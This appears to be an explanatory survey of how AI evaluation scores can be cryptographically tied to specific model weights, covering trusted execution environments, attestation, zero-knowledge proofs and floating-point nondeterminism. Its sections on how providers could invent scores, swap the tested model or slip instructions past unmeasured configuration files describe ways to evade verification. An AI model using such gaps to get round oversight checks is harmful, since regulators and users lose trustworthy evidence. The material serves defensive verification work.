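# Binding AI evaluation results to model weights with trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

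## What an evaluation result claims and how it could be checked

To evaluate an AI model, someone gives it a set of tasks, records its answers and turns them into a score. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish these scores for both safety and ability. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Many of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and outsiders can only send in text and read the replies. Binding an evaluation result to a model means producing evidence that a stated score came from specific weights, evaluation code and test data, and from nothing else. Most proposals rely either on processors that sign a record of what they ran or on cryptographic proofs that a computation was done as claimed.

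Suppose a developer reports that its closed model refused 98% of harmful prompts, 490 out of 500. A reader has to trust the developer about many things, beginning with which weights it tested. The developer may have tested an older version than the one it sells, or the full-size model when customers get a compressed copy. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to four bits per weight. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, against 58.9% for the 16-bit version, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in. The rate of toxic answers was nearly the same (2.4% against 2.6%), so a reader cannot assume that compression affects every test equally.

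The evaluation code also affects the result. In the same experiment, the result rose from 51.4% to 57.4% when the researchers excluded answers that their program could not parse, although the model had not changed. Someone scoring a refusal test must similarly decide whether a lecture followed by a partial answer counts as a refusal. The test prompts may also be ones that no attacker would use, or ones that the developer used in training.

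Evaluators can also overlook settings that affect results and leave them out of their reports. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that Llama 3.2's standard prompt template inserts the current date before the user's question. Runs before and after midnight therefore gave the model different text, even though the configuration looked the same. In tests that ran over two calendar days, this alone caused up to 37.6% of prompts to diverge between machines.

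Last, the reader must trust that the developer reported the number the evaluation produced. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, point out that a dishonest provider can invent the outputs or the average. Outsiders can sometimes repeat a test through the model's public interface, at some expense, but a résumé screener or a system that a police force uses internally has no public interface.

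The claim behind a score can be written as

R = Score(Run(W, C, D, s))

where W stands for the weights, C for the evaluation code, D for the test data and s for the random seed, the number that starts the random choices a model makes when it picks its words. Run produces a transcript, the full record of what the model received and produced. Score turns the transcript into the result R. C includes the harness (the code that feeds tasks to the model, gives it tools and manages its context), the settings, and the code of the scorer. In the example D holds 500 prompts, and Score counts the refusals and divides by 500. Where the scorer is a second language model, its weights belong on the list too. Where it is a person, no file captures it.

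To bind R, the developer publishes it with commitments to W, C and D, which are short values that fix all three without revealing them. The developer also provides evidence that some W, C and D match these commitments and that running them gave R. The seed must be fixed too, or the developer could try a hundred seeds and report only the best result.

Such evidence can show whether a result is genuine but not whether the test was any good, as the people who build these systems acknowledge. South and colleagues write that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Bicakci (2026) makes the same distinction in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, which covers a system in which a public agency uses a language model to score grant proposals. The evidence can show that the declared model applied the declared rubric to the unaltered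 proposal, but not whether the score was fair.

### The parties and what each fears

The parties have reasons not to publish W, C and D. If they all did, anyone with enough computing power could repeat the run, and there would be little need for cryptography.

The developer worries that its weights will be stolen, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it and without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says it is working on confidential inference both to protect weights from increasingly capable attackers and to keep users' data private. In confidential inference, a model handles encrypted data that can be read only by servers that prove they are trustworthy.

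The evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret, because a developer who has seen them can train the model on the answers. It also cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the public gets. Schnabl and colleagues design for a case in which the developer will not share its weights, the evaluator shows its code and data only to a regulator, and the machines belong to a third party.

That third party, the machine's operator, is often a cloud company. It controls the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer among several customers. The threats Bicakci lists include an operator who uses this access to read the weights or the scoring rubric, and an insider who changes scores after the model has produced them. A lesser problem is that an honest operator cannot show that it did neither. In many evaluations the developer runs the machines itself, so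 the party with the most to gain from a good score also controls the computer.

Users worry that a provider could send their request to a cheaper model, or that an intruder on the server could alter the reply before it leaves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) notes that the reply would still read like a competent one. Users who enter medical or business secrets also want that information kept private.

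A regulator risks approving one model while the company runs another. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system in which developers would commit every saved version of a model, and the software around it, to at least one independent governing body without revealing them. A model might then have to pass a standard set of evaluations before anyone could use it, even inside the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic similarly envisions its proof system helping regulators who permit only approved models.

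### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash or to recover a file from its hash. H(W), the hash of the weights, can therefore serve as a fingerprint for a model that fills hundreds of gigabytes.

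A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data, so that the owner cannot change the data later. The simplest commitment is a hash of the data, but this does not hide data that are easy to guess. If an evaluator drew all its questions from a public collection, for example, anyone could hash likely selections and compare the results with the published value. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the data before hashing, and to disclose that number only when opening the commitment.

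A Merkle tree commits to many items at once and lets its owner reveal them one at a time. For example, an evaluator with 1,024 test prompts hashes each prompt, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one value is left, the root, which it publishes. To show later that a prompt belonged to the set, the evaluator discloses that prompt and ten neighbouring hashes, one for each level of the tree. Anyone can then recompute the root and compare it with the published one, while the other 1,023 prompts stay secret. A developer can commit to blocks of weights in the same way.

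A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. The holder computes the signature with the secret key, anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if the message has been changed. If a developer signs the sentence "the model refused 98%", the signature shows that the developer vouches for the number, but not how the number was produced. Connecting the number to the evaluation run requires evidence other than the developer's word.

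### Trusted hardware and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and encrypts its memory, so that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter it. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the hardware decrypts data only when the computation needs them, and this protection should hold even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. Early versions, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single process and had little memory. Newer ones, such as Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and AWS Nitro Enclaves, protect a whole virtual machine, which leaves room for a language model. Researchers have published several attacks on these systems. The RAND page repeats a claim that such enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, but that claim is advertising from a vendor, the digital-asset custodian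 Vaultody.

Outsiders need a way to tell a TEE from an ordinary computer, and attestation provides it. An attestation is a signed record of which software was loaded and which data that software reported. The signing key is inside the chip, and the record identifies the software by its measurement, a hash of the loaded program. According to Bicakci, the recipient checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the measurement matches a program the recipient has already approved, and that the record contains a nonce, a fresh random number the recipient sent a moment before. Without the nonce, someone could replay an old attestation.

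For an evaluation, the program inside the TEE can hash the weights and test data, run the test, and have the chip sign those hashes along with R. The measurement covers the program as loaded, but the weights usually arrive afterwards, so the recipient relies on the program to hash what it actually ran. The recipient must therefore be able to read the program's source code or trust someone who has. The recipient also relies on the hardware vendor, as Schnabl and colleagues concede of their own design, because whoever holds the vendor's keys could sign a false attestation.

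### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip's maker. The prover produces a proof that a computation was done correctly, and the verifier checks it. A proof of inference can show, for example, that there are weights W with hash h, and that running the model with these weights on input x gives output y. The proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing about the hidden inputs, in this case W, beyond the truth of this statement. The system of South and colleagues hides the weights but still reveals the model's general architecture.

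Cryptographers ask three things of such a scheme. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier, and zero-knowledge is the secrecy just described. Soundness is the property that matters most to the reader of a safety score: a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability. In symbols,

Pr[the verifier accepts a proof of a false statement] ≤ ε

where the designers choose an ε as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, usually on the assumption that the prover's computing power has some realistic limit. A developer who ran a different model would have to be absurdly lucky to produce a valid proof.

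The proofs in this field are mostly zkSNARKs, which are short and much quicker to check than to make. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes one such system, FlashProve, in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Its builders stated and proved completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge for their protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. South and colleagues apply the idea to evaluations by attaching a proof and H(W) to each answer on a test set, or by publishing one larger proof that also covers the calculation of the average.

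### Why the same model can give different answers

People who compute R from the same W, C, D and s may get different results because of the way computers add numbers, even though the formula implies a single value.

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because the machine rounds 1,004 to 1,000 after each addition. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The same thing happens on real machines, though they keep more digits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. It also reports that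 shuffling a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and summing it after each shuffle produced 102 different totals.

To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model adds up very long lists of products. Graphics processors (GPUs) split each sum into parts and then add the parts together, and the split varies with the hardware. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same tuning program on three types of Nvidia GPU to find the fastest way to multiply matrices, it selected the same configuration on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. The specialised circuits inside these chips also round in undocumented ways that differ between generations.

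The resulting errors are tiny, but they can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely, as they often are. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of the same model on the same question. The first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Both used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token instead of sampling at random, so the first run wrote "know", the second wrote "have", and the two continued from different texts.

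They repeated their tests under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests a machine handles together). For one small reasoning model, the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve. The competition's small size exaggerates the variation, since it has only 30 problems and each one moves the score by more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. The experiments did not measure refusals, but if refusals vary similarly, the developer's 98% might have been 97% on another machine without any dishonesty. The variation nearly vanished when the tests used 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit.

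Researchers disagree about what changes the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to thread scheduling, meaning which of many parallel threads finishes first. Thinking Machines, an AI company, rejects this explanation for language models because it ran one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same GPU and got identical bits every time. It argues that the main cause at hosted services is load. A busy server groups more requests into a batch, and the batch size changes how the GPU splits its sums, so one customer's answer depends on how many other requests the server is handling. Yuan and colleagues' measurements are broadly consistent with this explanation, since batch size was one of the things they varied.

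A verifier who re-runs a prompt and gets a different token cannot immediately tell whether the developer swapped the model or the GPU rounded differently, and a developer who did swap it can blame the rounding. FlashProve avoids this problem by proving an integer model, a version rewritten in whole-number arithmetic with every step exactly defined. However, a reply that the provider computed in ordinary floating point may differ from the one the proof covers. Cooper and colleagues instead fixed the order of addition in the model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic, and got identical bits from those layers on all three GPU types. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a paper presented by MIRI, leaves the GPU as it is and reproduces its rounding in software.

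### Four views on what to trust

Some researchers, including Schnabl and colleagues, would trust the hardware and run evaluations inside a TEE whose chip signs what it ran. Others, such as South and colleagues and the FlashProve team, want a mathematical proof that the committed weights gave the recorded answers, so that nobody has to trust a chip or its maker. A third group would let someone re-run the work, either in full or by comparing compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate values. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes the fingerprint method for catching a provider that has changed the model. Others would improve the tests first, arguing that a regulator learns little about a model from a genuine score on a poor test.

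## The case for running evaluations in trusted hardware

The main advantage of a TEE is that it runs ordinary software, so the developer can test its existing model without rewriting it in whole-number arithmetic. The harness and the scorer can run in the same protected space as the model, so a single signature can cover every step from W, C and D to R. The TEE also hides the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. On recent GPUs, a well-tuned system loses only a few percent of its speed. By contrast, Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, puts the slowdown from zero-knowledge proofs at several orders of magnitude.

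Gloria Z, who wrote the post during a fellowship at MIRI, also argues that regulators could build on equipment and software that companies already have commercial reasons to maintain. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil run AI services in TEEs to convince customers that the companies cannot read their messages. The customer's app checks an attestation before it sends anything, and an auditor would follow much the same steps. These attestations concern privacy, though, so someone would still have to add the test results.

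The whole case assumes that the chip keeps its secrets from whoever owns it, and researchers have broken that assumption for several chips.

### How an attestable audit works

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge developed the idea into a full protocol called Attestable Audits. The evaluator and a regulator first agree on C and D.

A TEE boots from a published, open-source image, which is the software package it will run. The program generates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but reading it requires the secret key, which never leaves the TEE. The chip signs an attestation that contains the public key and the measurement of the image. A developer who finds a valid signature and the expected measurement knows that only this program can read data encrypted with that public key.

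The developer checks the attestation, and its software then uses the public key to agree on a second key with the TEE, encrypts W with that second key and uploads it. The evaluator does the same with C and D, under a separate key. The machine's operator handles only encrypted files, and the developer and evaluator never hold each other's files. The developer uploads the weights after the TEE boots because Nitro Enclaves, the Amazon TEE that the researchers used, have no permanent storage, and a large file in the boot image would multiply the memory the TEE needs. Copying the model into the TEE took two minutes at most.

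Next, the TEE runs C on D against the model in a sandbox, a closed-off area within the virtual machine. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) explains that a TEE running untrusted code needs a sandbox because the chip measures the software only at boot. If the evaluation code later took over the virtual machine, it could change the program that computes the hashes, and the attestation would still show the original measurement.

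When the run ends, C hands over a single aggregated result. The TEE hashes the weights, the code and the data, and asks the chip to sign

A = Sign(m, H(W), H(C, D), R)

where m is the measurement of the boot image. The TEE publishes A in a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but never deletes old ones.

Schnabl and colleagues' pseudocode for this step differs from their description. It passes only the two hashes to the signing function and publishes R separately, so someone who implemented it as written could publish a genuine attestation next to an invented score. Their text and notation both include R in the attestation, so the pseudocode probably contains a mistake, but an implementer would have to correct it.

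Two more steps extend the protocol, one before the audit and one after it. In the first, the preparation step, a TEE compresses the full model, hashes both versions and signs a statement that the compressed version came from the full one. A developer needs this step when the full model does not fit in the TEE that will run the audit. The signature proves where the compressed model came from, but the audit score still applies only to the compressed model.

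In the inference step, a user talks to the audited model. A new TEE downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own attestation. The developer uploads the model again, and the TEE shuts down if the model's hash does not match the audited model's. The user sends an encrypted prompt and receives a reply with an attestation linking H(W), the prompt, the reply and R. If the reply is harmful, the user can show a regulator that a model with this score produced it. Schnabl and colleagues add that the check would also catch honest errors, such as a company deploying the wrong version.

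The audit requires a TEE for a few hours, but a developer who wants to give users this assurance has to serve the model from TEEs all the time.

### Security goals and gaps

Schnabl and colleagues set six goals for the design:

- Model verifiability: the attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
- Audit verifiability: the result belongs to an approved version of the evaluation.
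- Confidentiality: the weights and the test data stay secret.
- Transparency: anyone can look up the hashes of the boot image, the model and the evaluation, and repeat the steps that built the image.
- Statelessness: nothing from one user's session remains for the next, because each session gets a new virtual machine with blank memory and no disk.
- Output verifiability: a user can confirm which model wrote a reply.

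They design against an attacker who can read and alter all network traffic, and against one who controls the machine and can copy its memory or return the virtual machine to an earlier state. They do not try to stop an operator from switching the machine off, and they concede that a user could still learn something about the weights by asking the model enough questions. Their description leaves out the replacement of old keys and protection against replayed messages, both of which a working system would need.

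The design requires trust in the hardware vendor, but a developer could reduce this by running the same audit on several vendors' TEEs. A reader who trusted any one of the vendors could then accept the result. Hugenroth and colleagues propose the same arrangement for compiling software, where every machine should produce an identical file. Evaluation results are harder to compare across machines because different chips round differently and may give slightly different scores. A more serious drawback, which Schnabl and colleagues point out, is that each extra TEE holds another copy of the weights and questions, so a flaw in any one of them exposes both.

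An attestation also covers only what is included in its measurement. Gloria Z thinks that gaps in the measurement may be the most likely way for such a system to fail, and notes that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed them in its audit of WhatsApp's design. Settings loaded at startup can change how a program behaves. If the instructions that precede each test prompt are in a file that no hash covers, the developer could add a line telling the model to refuse anything doubtful without changing the attestation. Tinfoil addresses this by including a hash of its configuration file in the launch measurement. A small program runs first and enforces the file's settings.

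Reading the source code helps only if that code produced the program in the TEE. Hugenroth and colleagues also compile the software inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the hash of the source code to the finished program. In their tests, this added 42 seconds of start-up time and made compilation about 14% slower. A developer could use this method to show an auditor that a closed-source program was built from the code the auditor read.

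### The prototype and its price

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and ran it on Nitro Enclaves with the four-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: the knowledge test MMLU, the summarisation test XSum, and ToxicChat, used to measure how often the model wrote toxic text. They repeated the tests on ordinary CPUs and on an NVIDIA L40S GPU, which ran the uncompressed model.

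| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per hour | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $0.38 | $5.80 |
| No TEE, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $0.19 | $2.61 |
| No TEE, 8 CPU cores | 3.54 | $0.38 | $3.01 |
| No TEE, GPU | 202 | $0.89 | $0.12 |

The TEE was only about 10% slower than the same number of ordinary cores. It cost 2.2 times as much per token, mainly because the researchers had to rent a larger machine and leave part of it to the host system outside the TEE. Doing without a GPU added more to the cost, since ordinary CPUs cost nearly 22 times as much per token as the GPU. Together, the two effects made the TEE about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues' introduction gives 21.7 as the TEE's cost relative to a GPU, but by their own prices that is the ratio for CPUs without a TEE.

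The median summary in the XSum test was 38 tokens long. Generating 500 summaries of that length would take nearly three hours at the TEE's speed and about a minute and a half at the GPU's. The TEE's speed would be tolerable for a short test of a small model, but far too slow for a model a hundred times the size or for a test in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

The TEE had no clear effect on the scores. The model scored 51.4% on MMLU inside the TEE, and 52.6% and 48.6% in the two CPU runs outside it. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to random sampling, although their listed settings include a fixed seed. With 500 questions, chance can easily move a score by a few points.

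These measurements cover the benchmark runs. The researchers give a design and a security argument for the step in which a user checks a reply, but no timings. They expected that a version on suitable GPUs might reduce the overhead to about five times.

### Extending attestation to the GPU

NVIDIA released its first GPUs with a confidential mode in 2023. Each has its own signing key, which NVIDIA builds in at manufacture. When the GPU starts, it measures its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The program in the CPU's TEE opens an encrypted connection to the GPU, requests a signed report, and passes the report on with the CPU's attestation. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes an online service that checks the report and the attestation against a list of approved values. The model's owner releases the key that decrypts the weights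 only after this check.

This arrangement requires an evaluator to trust two manufacturers, usually NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD. The GPU's report identifies only the device and its firmware, so the program in the CPU's TEE has to provide the hashes of the weights and test data.

Large models run on several GPUs at once, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the confidential mode did not support this. NVIDIA has since added support in two stages. The first was a mode for machines with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, which attests all eight and the four switches between them. It leaves the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to save time, so someone who could tap those connections could read it. The newer Blackwell generation also encrypts that traffic, for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the Rubin generation as supported too.

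Eight Blackwell B200 GPUs have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs roughly 1,000 gigabytes at eight bits per weight, so even very large models can fit in one protected machine. Spreading a model over several machines is harder. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain that the protection blocks the usual fast route between GPUs in different machines, so data must pass through both machines' CPUs. They expect a coming hardware standard to restore the direct route, but they did not measure how much slower the route through the CPUs is.

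### What the protection costs on a GPU

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same eight-GPU machine with the protection on and off. The GPU did its calculations at the same speed either way. The delays came from communication, and above all from the encrypted channel through which the CPU gives the GPU its instructions. Each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer. With one 9-billion-parameter model, the serving software sent about 185 instructions for every step of text generation, which comes to

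185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

and matches the 2.28 milliseconds of delay that they measured. Each step took only 4.51 milliseconds without protection, so the delay made it half as long again.

Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the instructions for a whole step and sending them as one. In an artificial test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04. Copying each new token back to the CPU caused another delay, because the protection made the GPU wait for the copy to finish. On unmodified SGLang, a program for serving language models, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 34 to 39% of its output speed. With patches that moved the copying into the background, a 72-billion-parameter model lost about 1% in a typical test and 6.5% in the worst one.

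Encrypting the traffic between GPUs causes a performance loss that patches cannot remove. For MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four, with answers of 2,048 tokens. When they cut the answers to 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to about 14%, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt. The overhead of an evaluation therefore depends partly on the test, and is higher for multiple-choice questions answered with one letter than for questions that require long chains of reasoning.

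NVIDIA reports similar losses for Qwen3.5-397B, a larger model, on its B300 GPUs. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5% across fourteen combinations of load and prompt length. The company advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the fourteen combinations reached that level.

The least favourable figures come from Anonym, a Mozilla subsidiary that does not sell the technology. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a single H100 rented from Google Cloud. Without protection, it produced 17.7% more tokens per second with the small model Mistral-7B and 21.1% more with Qwen3-30B-A3B. With protection on, users also waited 22 to 28% longer for the first token. Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause, so the older chip, the software or the cloud set-up could explain the difference from the Blackwell results. They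 advise operators to reserve an extra 15 to 25% of capacity.

Even this is far below the fivefold overhead that Schnabl and colleagues hoped for. An evaluation that used $10,000 of GPU time would cost about $12,000 by Wang and colleagues' figures, and about $10,300 by Asad and Grunseid's figures for MiniMax-M2.7. Loading the model also takes longer because the encrypted link between CPU and GPU is at least 15 times slower, but this adds only about half a minute for a compressed model of MiniMax-M2.7's size. Asad and Grunseid did not time the start-up of the protected machine or the attestation itself. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time check at start-up, which adds nothing to later requests.

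All three teams measured speed, but none produced a signed score. Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that researchers had demonstrated the verification techniques with small models in CPU TEEs and still needed to test them with frontier models. The hardware for a large attested evaluation is on sale, but the evidence that such an evaluation would work comes from combining a protocol test on a small model with speed tests on large ones.

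A TEE keeps the model's weights and number format the same, but it can slightly change the arithmetic. The protection disables one feature of the switches between GPUs, which forces some routines to use a different method. It also disrupts the timing measurements that software uses to choose the fastest routine. A protected machine may therefore add numbers in a different order from an unprotected one and occasionally pick a different token. The signature still shows what the protected machine did, but someone who repeats the test elsewhere may get different text.

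### Audits among several distrustful parties

The idea of testing a model that outsiders may not see is older than these systems. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) describes an external auditor who learns only the tests' output but can be sure that the tests ran correctly. In November 2023 OpenMined, which develops privacy software, published a guide to auditing an AI model that someone else owns. Schnabl and colleagues cite the guide as an earlier use of TEEs for evaluation, but say that it lacked generality and reproducibility.

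TikTok began a similar project, ManaTEE, in 2024 and later released it as open source through the Linux Foundation. *ManaTEE*, by two of the company's employees, Sun and Choi, describes how a developer and a partner would use it. They agree on an evaluation script, which can come from lm-evaluation-harness, a popular collection of benchmarks. The TEE runs the script on the hidden model and signs the result, together with a nonce and hashes of the model and the script. Unlike Attestable Audits, the procedure does not keep the script secret from the developer, so it suits public benchmarks better than secret test questions. The paper also lists no hash of the test data, so the script's hash would have to cover the data in some way. Sun and Choi say the system guards against cherry-picked results, but signing a single run is not enough to do that. They give no figures for speed or cost.

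Audits can involve more parties than a developer and an evaluator. One company may own the weights, another may own the test questions, and a third may have written the scorer. According to *Cove*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, existing systems need a custom protocol for each such arrangement. *Cove* instead proposes reusable building blocks, each a computation with its own attestation, that the parties connect into a multi-stage audit. Attestable Audits already has a fixed chain of this kind, in which the attestation from the preparation step supports the one from the audit, and both support the one the user receives. With Cove, the parties could build a different chain without designing its security from scratch.

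The paper applies the building blocks to three tasks: serving a model with attested capabilities, running a confidential benchmark, and letting two parties verify capabilities between them. Only the benchmark has an end-to-end demonstration, which uses Intel TDX and dstack, an open-source framework for running applications in TEEs. Because dstack also supports NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, the same workflow could probably be extended to larger models.

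Loading several parties' files into one TEE creates a risk that encryption does not address, because the parties' programs can then access each other's data. In Attestable Audits, the evaluator's code runs alongside the decrypted weights, and the developer never sees that code. Malicious code could leak parts of the weights through its results. A single aggregated score can carry little of this data, but full transcripts could carry much more.

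*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) finds this problem in Cocos AI, a platform for confidential machine learning. Cocos can include a list of a computation's datasets and programs in its attestation. The list does not specify which program may read which data or what may leave the TEE, and nothing prevents two programs inside from being used together to leak information. 2cVM adds rules for data access and output that every party can verify and that still apply after the computation ends.

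### Confidential inference

Developers of large models also have a reason to adopt trusted hardware, since it can protect their weights from theft. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, outlines how this could work even on AI chips without a full confidential mode. Most of the server software stays outside the protected area, where engineers can change it freely. Only a small program called the loader, which runs in a separate virtual machine, can decrypt the weights and the users' prompts. It sends them to the AI chip and encrypts the replies before they leave.

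The loader runs only programs that carry a signature from Anthropic's build system, which shows that several engineers have reviewed the code. A separate keyserver holds the decryption keys and releases them after a security chip has measured each stage of the loader's start-up and the result matches the approved version. Since the AI chip may not be able to share encrypted memory with the CPU, Anthropic would still rely on its cloud providers for physical security and the hypervisor. An outside evaluator who did not trust those providers would get a weaker guarantee than from a GPU with its own attestation.

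The design protects secrets. It does not produce evaluation results but could support them, because a keyserver controls which software can use a model. Anthropic is considering letting other parties validate the code and run their own keyservers to better protect data. A regulator that ran a keyserver could withhold the key for any model without an attested safety score. Anthropic does not propose this use. It called the work an early sketch and said it was too soon to predict which features might result.

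## The case for cryptographic proofs of the model's answers

Cryptographic proofs appeal to people who do not want to rely on a chip or its maker. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a proof system for language models, compares proofs with trusted hardware, re-running the work and statistical fingerprints. Solberg argues that only a proof rests on cryptographic assumptions alone, and that anyone can check it at any later time without the weights.

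A cryptographic proof would suit a safety score that people may dispute years later. If someone extracts a chip's signing key, readers can trust an old attestation only if a public log shows that it predates the theft. A proof also lets the developer use any hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that attestation ties a provider to certain GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. To check an answer by re-running the work, the verifier needs the weights, the full text that the model received and the random seed, none of which customers of a closed model have.

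### The scheme of South and colleagues

South and colleagues gave the first full account of how to use such proofs for evaluations, though the idea was older. zkCNN, a 2021 system, could already prove the accuracy of convolutional networks, which mostly process images, and later papers had mentioned verified accuracy as a possible use. South and colleagues added an analysis of who might cheat and how, several ways to publish the results, and a working program, ezkl, that accepts many kinds of model.

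Besides invented scores, they consider a developer that tests one model honestly and then serves another. They compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars cut their emissions only during tests. An AI company could train a model for safety, report the safety results, and then serve the version without the safety training because it performs better.

To rule out both frauds, the developer first converts its model to ONNX, a standard file format, and ezkl turns the file into a circuit. A circuit here is a long list of equations, or constraints, that all hold only if every operation in the model is correct. The set-up also creates a proving key pk for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else. The developer then runs the model on the test data as usual and saves each input x and output y. From these it makes one proof π per answer:

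Prove(pk, W, x, y) → π, which contains H(W) and y

The simplest way to publish the results is to put all the proofs and outputs in one file. Anyone can then compute the score or look for results the developer did not report, such as a face recognition system being more accurate for white men than for other people. But competitors could use the outputs to train a copy of the model. A developer who wants to keep the outputs private can make one more proof, which shows that the individual proofs are all valid and share the same H(W), and that the hidden outputs give the stated accuracy. The developer could also merge the proofs while leaving the outputs visible, but South and colleagues think this is useful mainly on blockchains.

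Once the model is in use, a customer who receives a suspicious reply can challenge the developer to prove that the committed model gives that reply. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove", because the model answers at once and the proof comes later. The proof shows that the developer has a model with hash H(W) that gives this reply, but not that the developer used that model to answer the customer. This limitation matters less for an evaluation, where the claim is only that some committed model earns the score.

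South and colleagues tried the system on eight small models. Each row gives the resources needed to prove a single inference, which for a language model means one token.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 13 KB | 715 KB |
| Support vector machine | 30 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 23 KB | 16 MB |
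| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 0.02 s | 26 KB | 276 MB |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 21 KB | 14 MB |
| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 KB | 390 MB |
| LSTM (older type of text model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 KB | 4.1 GB |
| nanoGPT (small language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |
| Image decoder | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |

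Checking a proof always took little work, but producing one could take much more, depending on the number of operations more than on the number of parameters. nanoGPT has a quarter of the image decoder's parameters but needed 4.7 times as many constraints, and its proof took nearly twenty times as long. At 46 minutes per token, a test with 500 one-token answers would take 16 days on one machine. The developer could shorten this by making the proofs in parallel, since an ordinary run of the model produces all the tokens first. South and colleagues found that the size of the proving key, which must fit in memory, limited them more than the proving time did.

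Provers have since become much faster. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports proving a GPT-2 inference in less than 25 seconds, and the newest systems handle models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

The ezkl system requires trust in the people who created its public parameters, but not in a chip maker. The parameters are generated from secret random numbers, which in practice many people contribute in a public ceremony. Anyone who knew all of these numbers could forge proofs, so the parameters are safe if at least one contributor destroys their number. Sable avoids the ceremony because its commitments use only hash functions and error-correcting codes.

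### Turning the model into whole numbers

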